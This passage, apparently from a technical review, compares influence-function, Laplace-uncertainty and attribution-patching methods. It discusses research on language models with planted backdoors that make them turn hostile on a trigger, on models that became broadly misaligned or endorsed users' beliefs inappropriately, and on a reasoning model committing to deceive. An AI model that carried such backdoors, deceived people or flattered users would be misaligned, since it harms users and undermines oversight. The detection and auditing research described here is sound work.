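In the main test, Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, on 47,500 photographs from CIFAR-10. They estimated how training images influenced the losses on all 10,000 test images. They then retrained the network on 100 random subsets, keeping each image with a probability between 10% and 70%, and calculated the linear datamodeling score. They repeated the procedure with five seeds and varied how many training images they scored.

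Sampling matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error, and both beat GradSim and TRAK. EK-FAC was slightly ahead on larger sets of images and sampling on smaller ones. Kreer and colleagues could not rule out that EK-FAC's approximate curvature caused sampling's small lead, so the lead may not come from sampling's sensitivity to the shape of the loss. Each removal also changes the data most when the subsets are small, and sampling does not reduce the error from extrapolating that far.

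EK-FAC and sampling reached similar scores, although EK-FAC used a damping of 10⁻⁸ and the sampler's settings were equivalent to a damping of 50. With a damping of 50, all directions with curvature well below 50 count about equally, as they do in GradSim, yet sampling beat GradSim. One explanation is that most of the benefit comes from giving less weight to a few directions with very high curvature, which both EK-FAC and sampling do. This would require some curvatures well above 50, so measuring the largest ones would test it. In a sweep of the sampler's settings, the equivalent damping ranged from 0.3 to 1,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the score changed little as long as the loss along the chain levelled off.

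In the text experiment, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia. They scored 4,096 training sequences against 256 test sequences and fine-tuned 100 models on random halves of the training set.

| Method | Datamodeling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The score of 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings, so it is probably slightly too high. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to immature sampling practice. The comparison with GradSim supports this explanation, because perfect samples under a strong enough pull would rank documents just as GradSim does. The covariance formula therefore does not by itself explain a score that low.

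One possible cause is noise. If the chains took plain SGLD steps, they lost about 5% of their displacement along a flat direction at each step. Their 1,200 draws would then be equivalent to about 31 independent ones, enough to estimate a correlation only to within about 0.18. But the same calculation gives about ten independent draws for ResNet-9, where sampling did well, so noise may not be the whole explanation. The sampler also varied only the attention weights, although fine-tuning changed all the model's weights.

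### Similar images and different costs

Kreer and colleagues also compared the methods on Inception-v1, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. In three of four examples, the same training image was the most influential under both methods, but the methods sometimes disagreed about the sign of an image's influence. For a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to sampling but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different scales, since oranges help a model recognize fruit in general but can hurt its lemon predictions when it has to tell the two apart. A developer who deletes harmful examples would still have to choose which method to follow.

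Neither method did well on a query closer to safety, a reply in which an AI assistant describes its objective as helping people. The candidates were 400 training sequences for Pythia-2.8B. Neither method's top sequences had an obvious connection to the reply, and sampling mostly picked sequences that shared common tokens with it. Scores between single tokens made more sense, with links such as "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

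EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling on ResNet-9, but on the largest Pythia models, sampling was about a hundred times faster at scoring 400 sequences against 18 queries. Most of that hundredfold difference comes from fitting EK-FAC's curvature, which an analyst only has to do once. With 2,000 draws and a million documents, sampling would need 2 billion forward passes, while EK-FAC would need about a million gradients per query after its fit. In their conference slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues list scaling to 50 million tokens as one of sampling's limitations, and pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens.

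Nobody retrained models of that size to check the scores, and γ = 300 is a weak pull for them, so the accuracy of the scores obtained with the hundredfold speed-up has not been measured.

### Why degeneracy made little difference

A direction with exactly zero curvature leaves the Fisher matrix without an inverse, but this causes little trouble for influence functions. The curvature along a direction v is the average squared gradient component along v, taken over the training inputs and every label the model could give them. If that average is zero, every term in it is zero, including the one for the true label, so ∇ℓᵢ·v = 0 for every training example. The influence formula therefore multiplies the undefined part of the inverse by zero, and with any positive damping the contribution from v is zero. For example, in the two-weight network f(x) = abx at a = b = 1, every example's gradient lies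 along (1, 1), so it has no component along the flat direction (1, −1).

The quartic example failed so badly because the new data had a slope along the flat direction. Existing training examples can't have a slope along an exactly flat direction, but they can have small slopes along nearly flat ones, where the choice of damping matters.

Ordinary examples may have little slope in the flat directions. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, computed the full Hessian of an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. They had planted a backdoor in it, a hidden pattern that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal images, while images with the backdoor pattern required 1,605 directions to reach the same share. Retraining on random subsets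 of ordinary photographs may therefore barely test the flat directions. Removing the examples that planted a backdoor would be a harder test, and closer to what a safety team needs.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used this difference to detect backdoors. They sampled weights and measured how the loss on a model's own answer correlated with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that the model produced the answer in an unusual way. In one test, a language model had a backdoor that made it respond with hostility whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The method ranked a backdoored prompt as more suspicious than a normal one 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of four detectors based on activations. The sampled correlations therefore contain useful information, but sampling may not have been necessary. Their explanation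 uses only the Gaussian approximation, so a damped influence function might detect the same backdoors.

The retraining score may also hide differences. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) notes that a high rank correlation can coexist with large errors in the predicted effects. Kreer and colleagues' formula also ranks the test images within each retrained network, instead of ranking the networks for each test image. A method that gave every training image the same score for a given test image would contain no information about which training images matter, but it could still do well under this formula if its scores happened to follow the difficulty of the test images.

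The scores also varied a lot between seeds, but sampling and EK-FAC stayed close to each other within each seed, which suggests that the two methods share most of their error. One likely source of this error is that the analysed network had trained for eight epochs, while each retrained network trained for one. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of removing data.

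### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the retraining comparison as of early December 2026. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three influence methods on language models they trained with and without particular facts or grammatical constructions, but they did not test sampling.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both EK-FAC and sampling while studying when models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They rewrote the responses in selected fine-tuning examples so that they declined to answer. Under both methods, the rewritten examples scored as more favourable to declining than the originals. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the rewriting was a large change that would obviously favour declining.

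Their deletion experiments are more worrying for an audit. In a version of the study about refusing harmful requests, they used EK-FAC to find the examples that should strengthen refusal most and those that should weaken it most. On one benchmark of harmful prompts, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.792 before any change. Deleting either group and retraining gave the same score, 0.784. Rewriting the responses in the supposedly strengthening group to encourage refusal raised the score to 0.880, and rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.334, although rewriting random examples to encourage compliance lowered it almost as much, to 0.346. So a developer could not have used the influence scores to predict the effect of deletion.

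### Influence changes during training

All these comparisons estimate influence at one checkpoint. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* argues that a document's influence depends on what the model is learning at the time. Suppose the posterior is split between two kinds of solution, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance of two losses is then

Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] = π_U Cov_U + π_V Cov_V + π_U π_V ΔᵢΔⱼ

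where Cov_U and Cov_V are the covariances within each kind of solution, and Δᵢ is the difference in average loss on example i between them. The last term is largest when the probabilities are equal. If changing from U to V lowers one loss by 2 nats and the other by 1, it reaches 0.5. If the change improves one example and worsens the other, the term is −0.5 and can reverse the sign of the total. A chain held close to one checkpoint may never visit both kinds of solution, so experiments have to show whether real influence estimates behave this way.

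The first experiment trained a two-layer linear network on eight animals and plants, each with a list of features. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. The dog example helped it learn about sparrows while it was learning what animals have in common, but interfered once it began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog and tracking the losses over time gave a similar pattern. The published curves used the sampler settings that best matched this retraining, so the close match is partly a result of tuning. But the damped influence function also gave a similar pattern, so an analyst can observe the changes without sampling.

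When the experimenters removed the dog for only 100 epochs, removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about cats the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most.

Language models showed similar changes. In Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets helped each other early in training and later harmed each other. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated sequence grew until about step 30,000 and then declined.

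The researchers also tested whether such changes have practical consequences. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, they gave tokens in repeated sequences four times their normal weight for 500 steps, and varied when those steps occurred. All runs had the same initial weights and data order. Extra weight before step 1,500 delayed or prevented the formation of the attention heads in the induction circuit. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of around step 7,000.

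An audit of only the final checkpoint can miss influence that a document had earlier in training. A score near zero could mean that the document never mattered, or that it shaped the model early and changing its weight now has little effect. A document with a negative score could have been harmful when the behaviour first formed. If stories about evil AIs shaped a model's expectations early in pretraining, there might be little sign of it in the final weights. Estimating influence at several saved checkpoints would show when a document's influence changed, and sampling takes relatively little compute for this if the auditor has only a few hundred suspect documents.

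Adding up influence over all of training has a different drawback, because helpful and harmful periods can cancel out. The total is still the more relevant number for a developer deciding whether to delete a document from the next training run, but someone trying to find out how the behaviour arose, or when to intervene, needs the influence for each period.

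## Laplace approximations of a network's uncertainty

Developers need a sound estimate of a model's uncertainty if they want it to abstain, hand the case to a person or raise an alarm when an input is unlike its training data. A network's output probabilities are often too confident. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian-LoRA* that language models guess even when uncertain, especially after fine-tuning on small datasets.

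The Bayesian approach is to predict with many sets of weights that all fit the training data and measure how much the predictions differ. The Laplace approximation produces these weights with little compute by drawing them from a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, with covariance (tH + γI)⁻¹. This Gaussian is widest along flat directions, so those directions matter more here than they did for influence scores.

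### Samples along a flat direction

Take the two-weight network f(x) = abx, trained to a = b = 1 on the target f(x) = x, with t = 10,000 and γ = 1. Let u be the displacement along (1, 1)/√2 and v the displacement along (1, −1)/√2. Then

ab = 1 + √2 u + ½(u² − v²)

At a = b = 1, the loss (ab − 1)² has curvature 4 along u, the direction in which both weights increase equally, and none along v, the direction in which one weight increases as the other decreases by the same amount. The Gaussian therefore has a standard deviation of 0.005 in u and 1 in v. Weights that fit the data lie on the curve ab = 1, but changing v moves the weights along a straight line that touches this curve at only one point. At v = 1 the weights are about 1.71 and 0.29, so their product is 0.5 rather than 1.

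The linearized Laplace method keeps the same Gaussian but replaces the network's output with its first-order expansion in the weights. At x = 1 that expansion is 1 + √2u, so v has no effect. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the prediction at x = 1. The second column is for a network that computes the same function with a = 2 and b = ½.

| Method | Trained to a = b = 1 | Trained to a = 2, b = ½ |
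|---|---|---|
| Sampled Laplace | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 0.76 ± 0.33 |
| Linearized Laplace | 1.000 ± 0.007 | 1.000 ± 0.007 |
| True localized posterior | 1.000 ± 0.007 | 1.000 ± 0.007 |

Sampled Laplace underfits, because its average prediction is far from a target that the data determine almost exactly. It also produces different results for two networks that behave identically.

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) extends this explanation to large networks. It separates directions in weight space that change the predictions on the training data from those that don't. The data do not constrain the second kind, so the Gaussian's spread along those directions comes entirely from the prior. Moving along such a direction leaves a linearized network's training predictions exactly unchanged, but a large enough step changes the real network's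 predictions.

On MNIST digits, with a network of 44,000 weights, sampled Laplace classified 14.6% of test images correctly and linearized Laplace 92.6%. Roy and colleagues also tried a random walk that recalculates the directions after every small step, so it can follow curves such as ab = 1. The walk classified 98.7% correctly. Linearized Laplace corresponds to taking the whole walk in a single step. As their explanation predicts, sampled Laplace underfitted less when they added training data, which leaves fewer directions unconstrained. The walk is slower than ordinary Laplace sampling, and the usual shortcuts for large networks, such as treating each layer's curvature separately, break the invariance it relies on.

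### Why a second approximation helps

Approximating the output as well as the loss improves the result because it makes the predictions consistent with the Gaussian. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, point out that practitioners usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the exact curvature of the linearized network's loss. The Gaussian therefore already describes uncertainty about the linearized network.

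Their two-parameter example has no symmetry like the one between a and b. The network computes 5 tanh(wx + b) and classifies points on the left as 0 and points on the right as 1. They drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. All the samples had positive slopes w, and their distribution was skewed. The Gaussian is symmetric and extends to negative slopes, where the real network reverses the two classes.

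The linearized network does not reverse predictions far from the boundary, because the derivative of tanh is close to zero there and even a large change in w barely moves the network's output. The linearized predictions closely resembled those from HMC, while the sampled ones underfitted. A Gaussian that is too wide on one side of the trained weights is therefore enough to cause underfitting, even without exactly flat directions.

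Immer and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether it was more uncertain about pictures of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 photographs. The detection score is the probability that a random house-number picture gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

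| Method | Accuracy | Detection score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.792 | 0.066 |
| Sampled Laplace | 21.7% | 0.689 | 0.095 |
| Sampled Laplace with damping | 80.8% | 0.783 | 0.052 |
| Linearized Laplace | 81.4% | 0.843 | 0.084 |

Damping restored accuracy by making the Gaussian narrower, but detection was then no better than with the trained network alone. Roy and colleagues likewise warn that a strong prior reduces underfitting but shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero. An analyst who checks only accuracy could therefore approve an alarm that doesn't improve detection. Linearized Laplace improved detection but had a larger calibration error than the trained network, so detection and calibration need separate tests.

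### How the prior sets the size of the alarm

Let J be the gradient of one output with respect to the weights at a new input, and let vᵢ be the directions of curvature κᵢ. The linearized method gives that output the variance

Σ (J·vᵢ)² / (tκᵢ + γ)

In a flat direction vᵢ, the denominator is just γ. For a training input, J·vᵢ = 0, so the direction adds no variance to the prediction. But J·vᵢ can be large for an unfamiliar input, which makes flat directions useful for flagging such inputs even though they ruin predictions from sampled weights.

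The size of that signal depends on the prior strength γ, which the analyst chooses. If most of an input's variance comes from flat directions, halving γ almost doubles that variance. The ranking of such inputs hardly changes, but more of them cross a fixed threshold for abstaining. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) notes that tuning γ after training is crucial in practice but lacks a theoretical justification.

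*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) disputes the view that Laplace approximations are inaccurate and need a lot of computation. Its software keeps every layer except the last at its trained values, fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights and tunes the prior afterwards. In the paper's comparisons, this usually worked better than fitting a Gaussian to all the weights, because it underfitted less. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so linearizing it in those weights introduces no error.

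They compared this default with several alternatives on CIFAR-10, including a second Laplace variant, chosen for robustness to changed data, and an ensemble of separately trained networks. The table shows each method's average confidence on unfamiliar images, where lower is better, and its detection score.

| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 76.1% | 0.921 |
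| Ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 69.4% | 0.906 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, robust variant | 55.7% | 0.924 |

Both Laplace versions made the network less confident on unfamiliar images but hardly changed how well it distinguished them from familiar ones. On MNIST, their detection scores were slightly below the trained network's. Both versions would help a system that abstains when confidence falls below a fixed threshold. If the developer can adjust the threshold for each method, they offer little over the trained network's probabilities, and the ensemble does better.

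Last-layer Laplace adds almost no computation, while the alternatives take several times as much to train or run. Daxberger and colleagues also tested it on five more realistic datasets, including tissue slides from different hospitals and online comments about different groups of people. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the trained network and competitive with ensembles, but so was temperature scaling, which only divides the raw outputs by one tuned number.

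A last-layer Laplace approximation can also fail to flag strange inputs, because it treats the earlier layers as certain. If those layers map a strange input to nearly the same features as a familiar one, the approximation gives both nearly the same uncertainty.

### The 2020 test

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) tested the Laplace approximation in a setting where singular learning theory predicts how the error falls. If a network can represent the true function, the expected error of the full Bayesian prediction falls like λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A single trained network's error falls like C/n, where C is generally larger than λ.

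The experiments used small regression networks with three inputs and three outputs, trained on data from a network of the same form. The early layers were frozen, with a distribution over either the last two layers (18 weights) or the last layer alone. For each method, a line was fitted to the error against 1/n, so a lower slope is better. The ranges cover four architectures trained on full batches.

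| Method | Slope of the error against 1/n |
|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 1.4 to 10.7 |
| HMC, last two layers | 0.8 to 9.7 |
| HMC, last layer | 1.3 to 6.4 |
| Laplace, last two layers | infinite |
| Laplace, last layer | 1,121 to 2,155 |

In Murfet and colleagues' other experiments, the two-layer Laplace results were again infinite or undefined, which they attribute to numerical instability from the degenerate Hessian. They had expected last-layer Laplace to be sound in theory. Its slopes in the table are finite but about 200 to 1,400 times those of the trained network.

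The Gaussian approximation is unlikely to explain that last-layer result. With the earlier layers fixed, the output is linear in the last layer's weights. The noise and the prior are both Gaussian, so the posterior over those weights is exactly Gaussian. A correct Laplace calculation should have come close to HMC, so the mismatch suggests a problem in the computation, perhaps in the scale of the covariance. The test is therefore weak evidence against last-layer Laplace. The failure over two layers fits the theory better.

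HMC also had trouble. Sampling only the last layer often gave lower errors than sampling both layers, even though sampling both is closer to the full Bayesian prediction. Murfet and colleagues suggest that the chains may explore the degenerate posterior poorly.

### Choosing between models

The same Gaussian gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence: the probability that a model would generate the training data if someone drew its weights from the prior. Researchers use it to choose between architectures and to set γ, which in turn affects when an alarm goes off. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with t = n, the Laplace estimate is

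log p(data) ≈ −nL(w₀) − (γ/2)‖w₀‖² − ½ Σ log(1 + nκᵢ/γ)

Each direction that the data constrain adds a penalty to the sum, and this penalty grows as the prior weakens. An exactly flat direction adds nothing. Lowering γ from 100 to 0.001 increases the penalty by about 5.8 nats for each direction that was already well constrained. A network with a thousand more such directions than another therefore loses about 5,800 nats relative to it, even if neither network's predictions change.

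*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) reports this sensitivity in 25 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. With γ = 100, models with a higher Laplace evidence tended to be more accurate. The correlation was negative at γ = 0.1 and more negative at 0.001, although changing γ had little effect on accuracy. Tuning γ by the evidence made the correlation positive again across the 25 models as a whole, but when a single γ was tuned for all layers, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks.

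Part of the problem is that a Gaussian has only one peak. Lotfi and colleagues generated data with mean sin(w) and gave w a uniform prior between −α and α. As α grows, the prior covers more values of w that fit the data equally well, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation includes only one peak, so its estimate of the evidence keeps falling.

Part of the problem would remain even if the evidence were exact. Lotfi and colleagues fitted two models to 100 points from a sum of nine sine and cosine frequencies. One model included all nine frequencies and the other only three. Both are linear in their weights, so the Laplace calculation is exact. The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, although the nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better. Poor predictions from a model trained on little data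 lower its evidence, even if the predictions improve quickly with more data.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores the model only on later data points, after it has learned from the earlier ones. It correlated positively with accuracy under both strong and weak priors, although the largest convolutional networks, which were poorly calibrated, did not follow the trend. They got similar results whether they estimated it with Laplace or by sampling with SGLD, so the choice of quantity mattered more here than the choice between the two methods.

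The Bayesian information criterion, a cruder score derived from the Laplace approximation, penalizes a model by (d/2) log n. Murfet and colleagues note that the correct penalty at a degenerate minimum is λ log n, which is half as large for the two-weight network.

Researchers also disagree about whether the Laplace evidence depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Lotfi and colleagues say that it does, while *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that it does not if the Hessian changes consistently with the coordinates. That argument covers relabelling a single solution, so it does not make the estimates equal at (1, 1) and (2, ½), which are different points in the same coordinates with curvatures of 4 and 8.5.

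### Good predictions from the wrong posterior

In the two-weight example, the Gaussian describes the weights badly but gives the right predictions once the output is linearized. The tanh example shows the same with HMC as the reference. Agreement on predictions therefore does not validate the Gaussian for other purposes. In the two-weight example, for instance, averaging the real loss over the Gaussian and multiplying by t gives a learning coefficient of 7,500, while the true value is ½.

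Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest distribution from some convenient family. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) shows that a small remaining gap between the two distributions does not guarantee a small prediction error, because different coefficients govern the gap and the error as the data grow. For linear networks, whether closeness to the posterior controls the prediction error depends on the layer sizes and the rank of the target. These results are about variational methods, but they are a reason to test the predictions of Laplace approximations directly too.

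More data may not make the posterior over a network's weights Gaussian soon enough for a Laplace approximation to work well. Wei and Lau plot this posterior for a network that computes the function a·tanh(bx). With 5,000 data points it is still far from Gaussian, even when the true weights are not at a degenerate point. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) approximates the distribution of predictions instead of the distribution of weights.

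Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) would be the most informative comparison for large networks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) explains that HMC gives exact samples in the limit of a long run, and Lotfi and colleagues cite it to support their view that Monte Carlo is significantly more accurate than Laplace on neural networks. But *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) argues that HMC is inefficient for networks that use ReLU, a very common activation function. Immer and colleagues used HMC as the reference for two parameters, and Murfet and colleagues used it for at most 18. *Laplace Redux* used a stochastic-gradient version of HMC that has errors of its own, so Laplace's better detection score there does not show that Laplace was closer to the true posterior.

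### Fine-tuned language models

For language models, researchers mostly apply the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a Gaussian to A and B after fine-tuning. It then linearizes the model's raw outputs around the trained adapter, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes.

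The product BA has the same symmetry as ab. Multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the model unchanged, so each rank-8 adapter has 64 flat directions. Since moving along them never changes the output, they should not contribute to an alarm, and linearizing the output removes their effect.

Laplace-LoRA's curvature approximation may bring some error back because, like EK-FAC, it treats each linear layer separately. In the two-weight network, treating a and b separately doubles the variance of the linearized prediction on familiar inputs, and the same could happen with A and B if they count as separate layers. Tuning γ cannot correct this, because the prior contributes almost none of the variance on those inputs.

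An uncertainty estimate that serves as an alarm has to be computed every time someone uses the model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Laplace-LoRA must backpropagate through the model at test time to build the covariance of its outputs, which limits its use when computing power is scarce. Lin and colleagues instead learn a distribution over the adapter during fine-tuning, which takes about 1.2 times the usual training computation. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, this cut calibration error by up to 84%.

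Better calibration can also come from a correction that has little to do with uncertainty about the weights. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) estimates γ before fine-tuning and compares it with the value that works best on validation data. The best value was close to the estimate for adapters trained under the estimated prior, but orders of magnitude smaller for adapters trained without a prior. The smaller values made the Gaussian much wider, which compensated for the adapters' overconfidence. The paper also notes that the Laplace evidence is calculated on the assumption that the trained weights are the peak of the posterior, which holds for LoRA only if training included the prior.

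Even a perfect posterior over the adapter would leave out uncertainty about the base model, because the method treats the base model's weights as known. Suppose a medical assistant learned a false claim in pretraining that fine-tuning did not correct. Every sampled adapter could then give the same wrong answer, and the estimated uncertainty would be too low to trigger a warning. A developer who wants the assistant to defer to a doctor in such cases would have to test it on questions the base model gets wrong, as well as on topics missing from the fine-tuning data.

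## Attribution patching compared with direct intervention

Researchers can use activation patching to find which parts of a network produced an answer. They run the model on two matched prompts, for example one about which country Barcelona is in and one about which country Beijing is in. They then copy the activation of one component, such as an attention head, from one run into the other. The component's effect is the resulting change in some score M, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

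Let a be the component's original activation and δ the change that the patch makes to it. Activation patching measures Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as ∇M·δ. Here the approximation is linear in the activations rather than in the weights or the data.

Measuring the exact effect of a component takes only one more run of the model. It requires no retraining and has no noise from random seeds, so researchers can directly measure the error in attribution patching's estimate. Doing this for every component is difficult because there are so many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations when a model with 70 billion parameters reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

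Even the exact effect measured by direct intervention depends on the chosen prompts and score, and patching one component at a time can miss heads that compensate for one another.

### Tracing a misaligned answer

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used attribution to look for the causes of bad behaviour. As components, they used the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which are directions in activation space that often have a recognizable meaning. They typically use about 2 million latents, too many to test one by one.

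Let aₜ be the activation at token t of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, dᵢ the direction of latent i, and gₜ the gradient of the loss on a given answer. Setting the latent to its average value changes that loss by approximately

−(gₜ·dᵢ)((aₜ − ā)·dᵢ)

A large positive value means the answer would be less likely without the latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this value over the prompt and subtracted the same quantity for a well-behaved answer to the same prompt. They did this for 35 pairs of answers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on false health information, and for 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

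In each case they tested the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model writes new answers. A comparison set of 100 latents, chosen because their activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one, contained fewer that changed the behaviour. The same latent, which responds to heated political writing, came first in both cases. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

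Steering gives good evidence that the shortlisted latents can cause the behaviour, but no evidence about the other latents, some of which may have received low scores by mistake. Dupre la Tour and Mossing themselves warn that the approximation is poor where the response is flat at the starting point, as on the plateau of a sigmoid.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied how different training methods teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They also estimated first, using attribution patching to shortlist five attention heads, and then measured those heads and the MLPs exactly by patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that training on reasoning about safety moved refusal from attention heads toward MLPs. They did not measure most heads exactly, so if attribution patching missed an important head, refusal would look more dependent on MLPs than it is.

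Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used attribution patching to rank heads by their role in the moments when a reasoning model becomes committed to deceiving someone. Patching fewer than 10% of the heads, selected in one setting such as a card game, also suppressed deception in other settings. Any heads the ranking missed matter less for this result, because it only requires the selected heads to be enough to suppress the behaviour, which patching them tests directly.

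### Weak correlations and missed components

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used attribution patching to score the connections between model components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

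The slope is weak evidence of overestimation. R² is the product of the two slopes obtained by regressing each set of scores on the other, so the reverse regression would have a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the exact effects are twice as large as the estimates. Random scatter produces both slopes. Syed and colleagues found better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying connections by moving the activation gradually from its original to its patched value. The effect grew quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

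The estimates were still useful for finding circuits. On two of three tasks, ranking connections by their estimates recovered previously identified circuits better than a much slower search based on activation patching. As with influence scores, a ranking can be useful even if the predicted effect sizes are wrong.

Syed and colleagues also point out that some choices of M make the method useless. If M is the divergence from the unpatched model's own predictions, it starts at its minimum, zero, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

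Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. If a patch changes a single key (the vector that a head compares with its query to decide where to attend), the attention weight follows a sigmoid σ(z), where z depends on how well the key and query match. Suppose the patch lowers z from 6 to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at z = 6 predicts a fall of only 0.03, which is more than thirty times too small. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward passes.

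Attribution patching can also mislead when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −0.99, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

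They worry more about missed components than about false alarms, because exact measurement will reveal an estimate that is too high, but a component whose estimate is too low is left off the shortlist and never measured. They therefore also patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist and compare the effects of subsets that contain a given component with the effects of those that don't. This gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed, provided that the effects of components roughly add up. A safety team needs this kind of evidence to claim that nothing else in the model contributes much to a behaviour.

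Kramár and colleagues expect attribution patching to work better for small components, such as neurons and attention heads, than for whole layers. Layers are also few enough to patch one by one.

### A second-order correction

A Taylor expansion separates the estimate from its error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect as

Δ = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation, not those of the loss with respect to the weights. The remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the curvature changes along the patch. Adding the middle term to the estimate corrects it to second order.

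That term can be computed without forming all of H. Differentiating the number ∇M·δ again gives the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and its dot product with δ is δᵀHδ. For long patches, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps, apply the second-order formula at the start of each step and add up the results, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

The sigmoid shows what each version does. The first row of the table is the saturated head from above, and the second is a patch that moves from the steep part of the curve to the flat part.

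| Change in z | First-order estimate | One second-order step | Five steps | Exact change in σ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.991 | −0.995 |
| 1 to 9 | +1.57 | −1.33 | +0.24 | +0.27 |

In the first row, a single step recovers only a fifth of the change because the curvature at z = 6 is almost as small as the slope. In the second row, the step increases the error and gets the sign wrong because it extrapolates the curvature at z = 1 far beyond the region where the curve bends that way.

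The same thing happened in a real model. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. In the name task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names. In the fact task, the second prompt replaces one token of a factual sentence with a random one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

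| Model and task | First-order estimate | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
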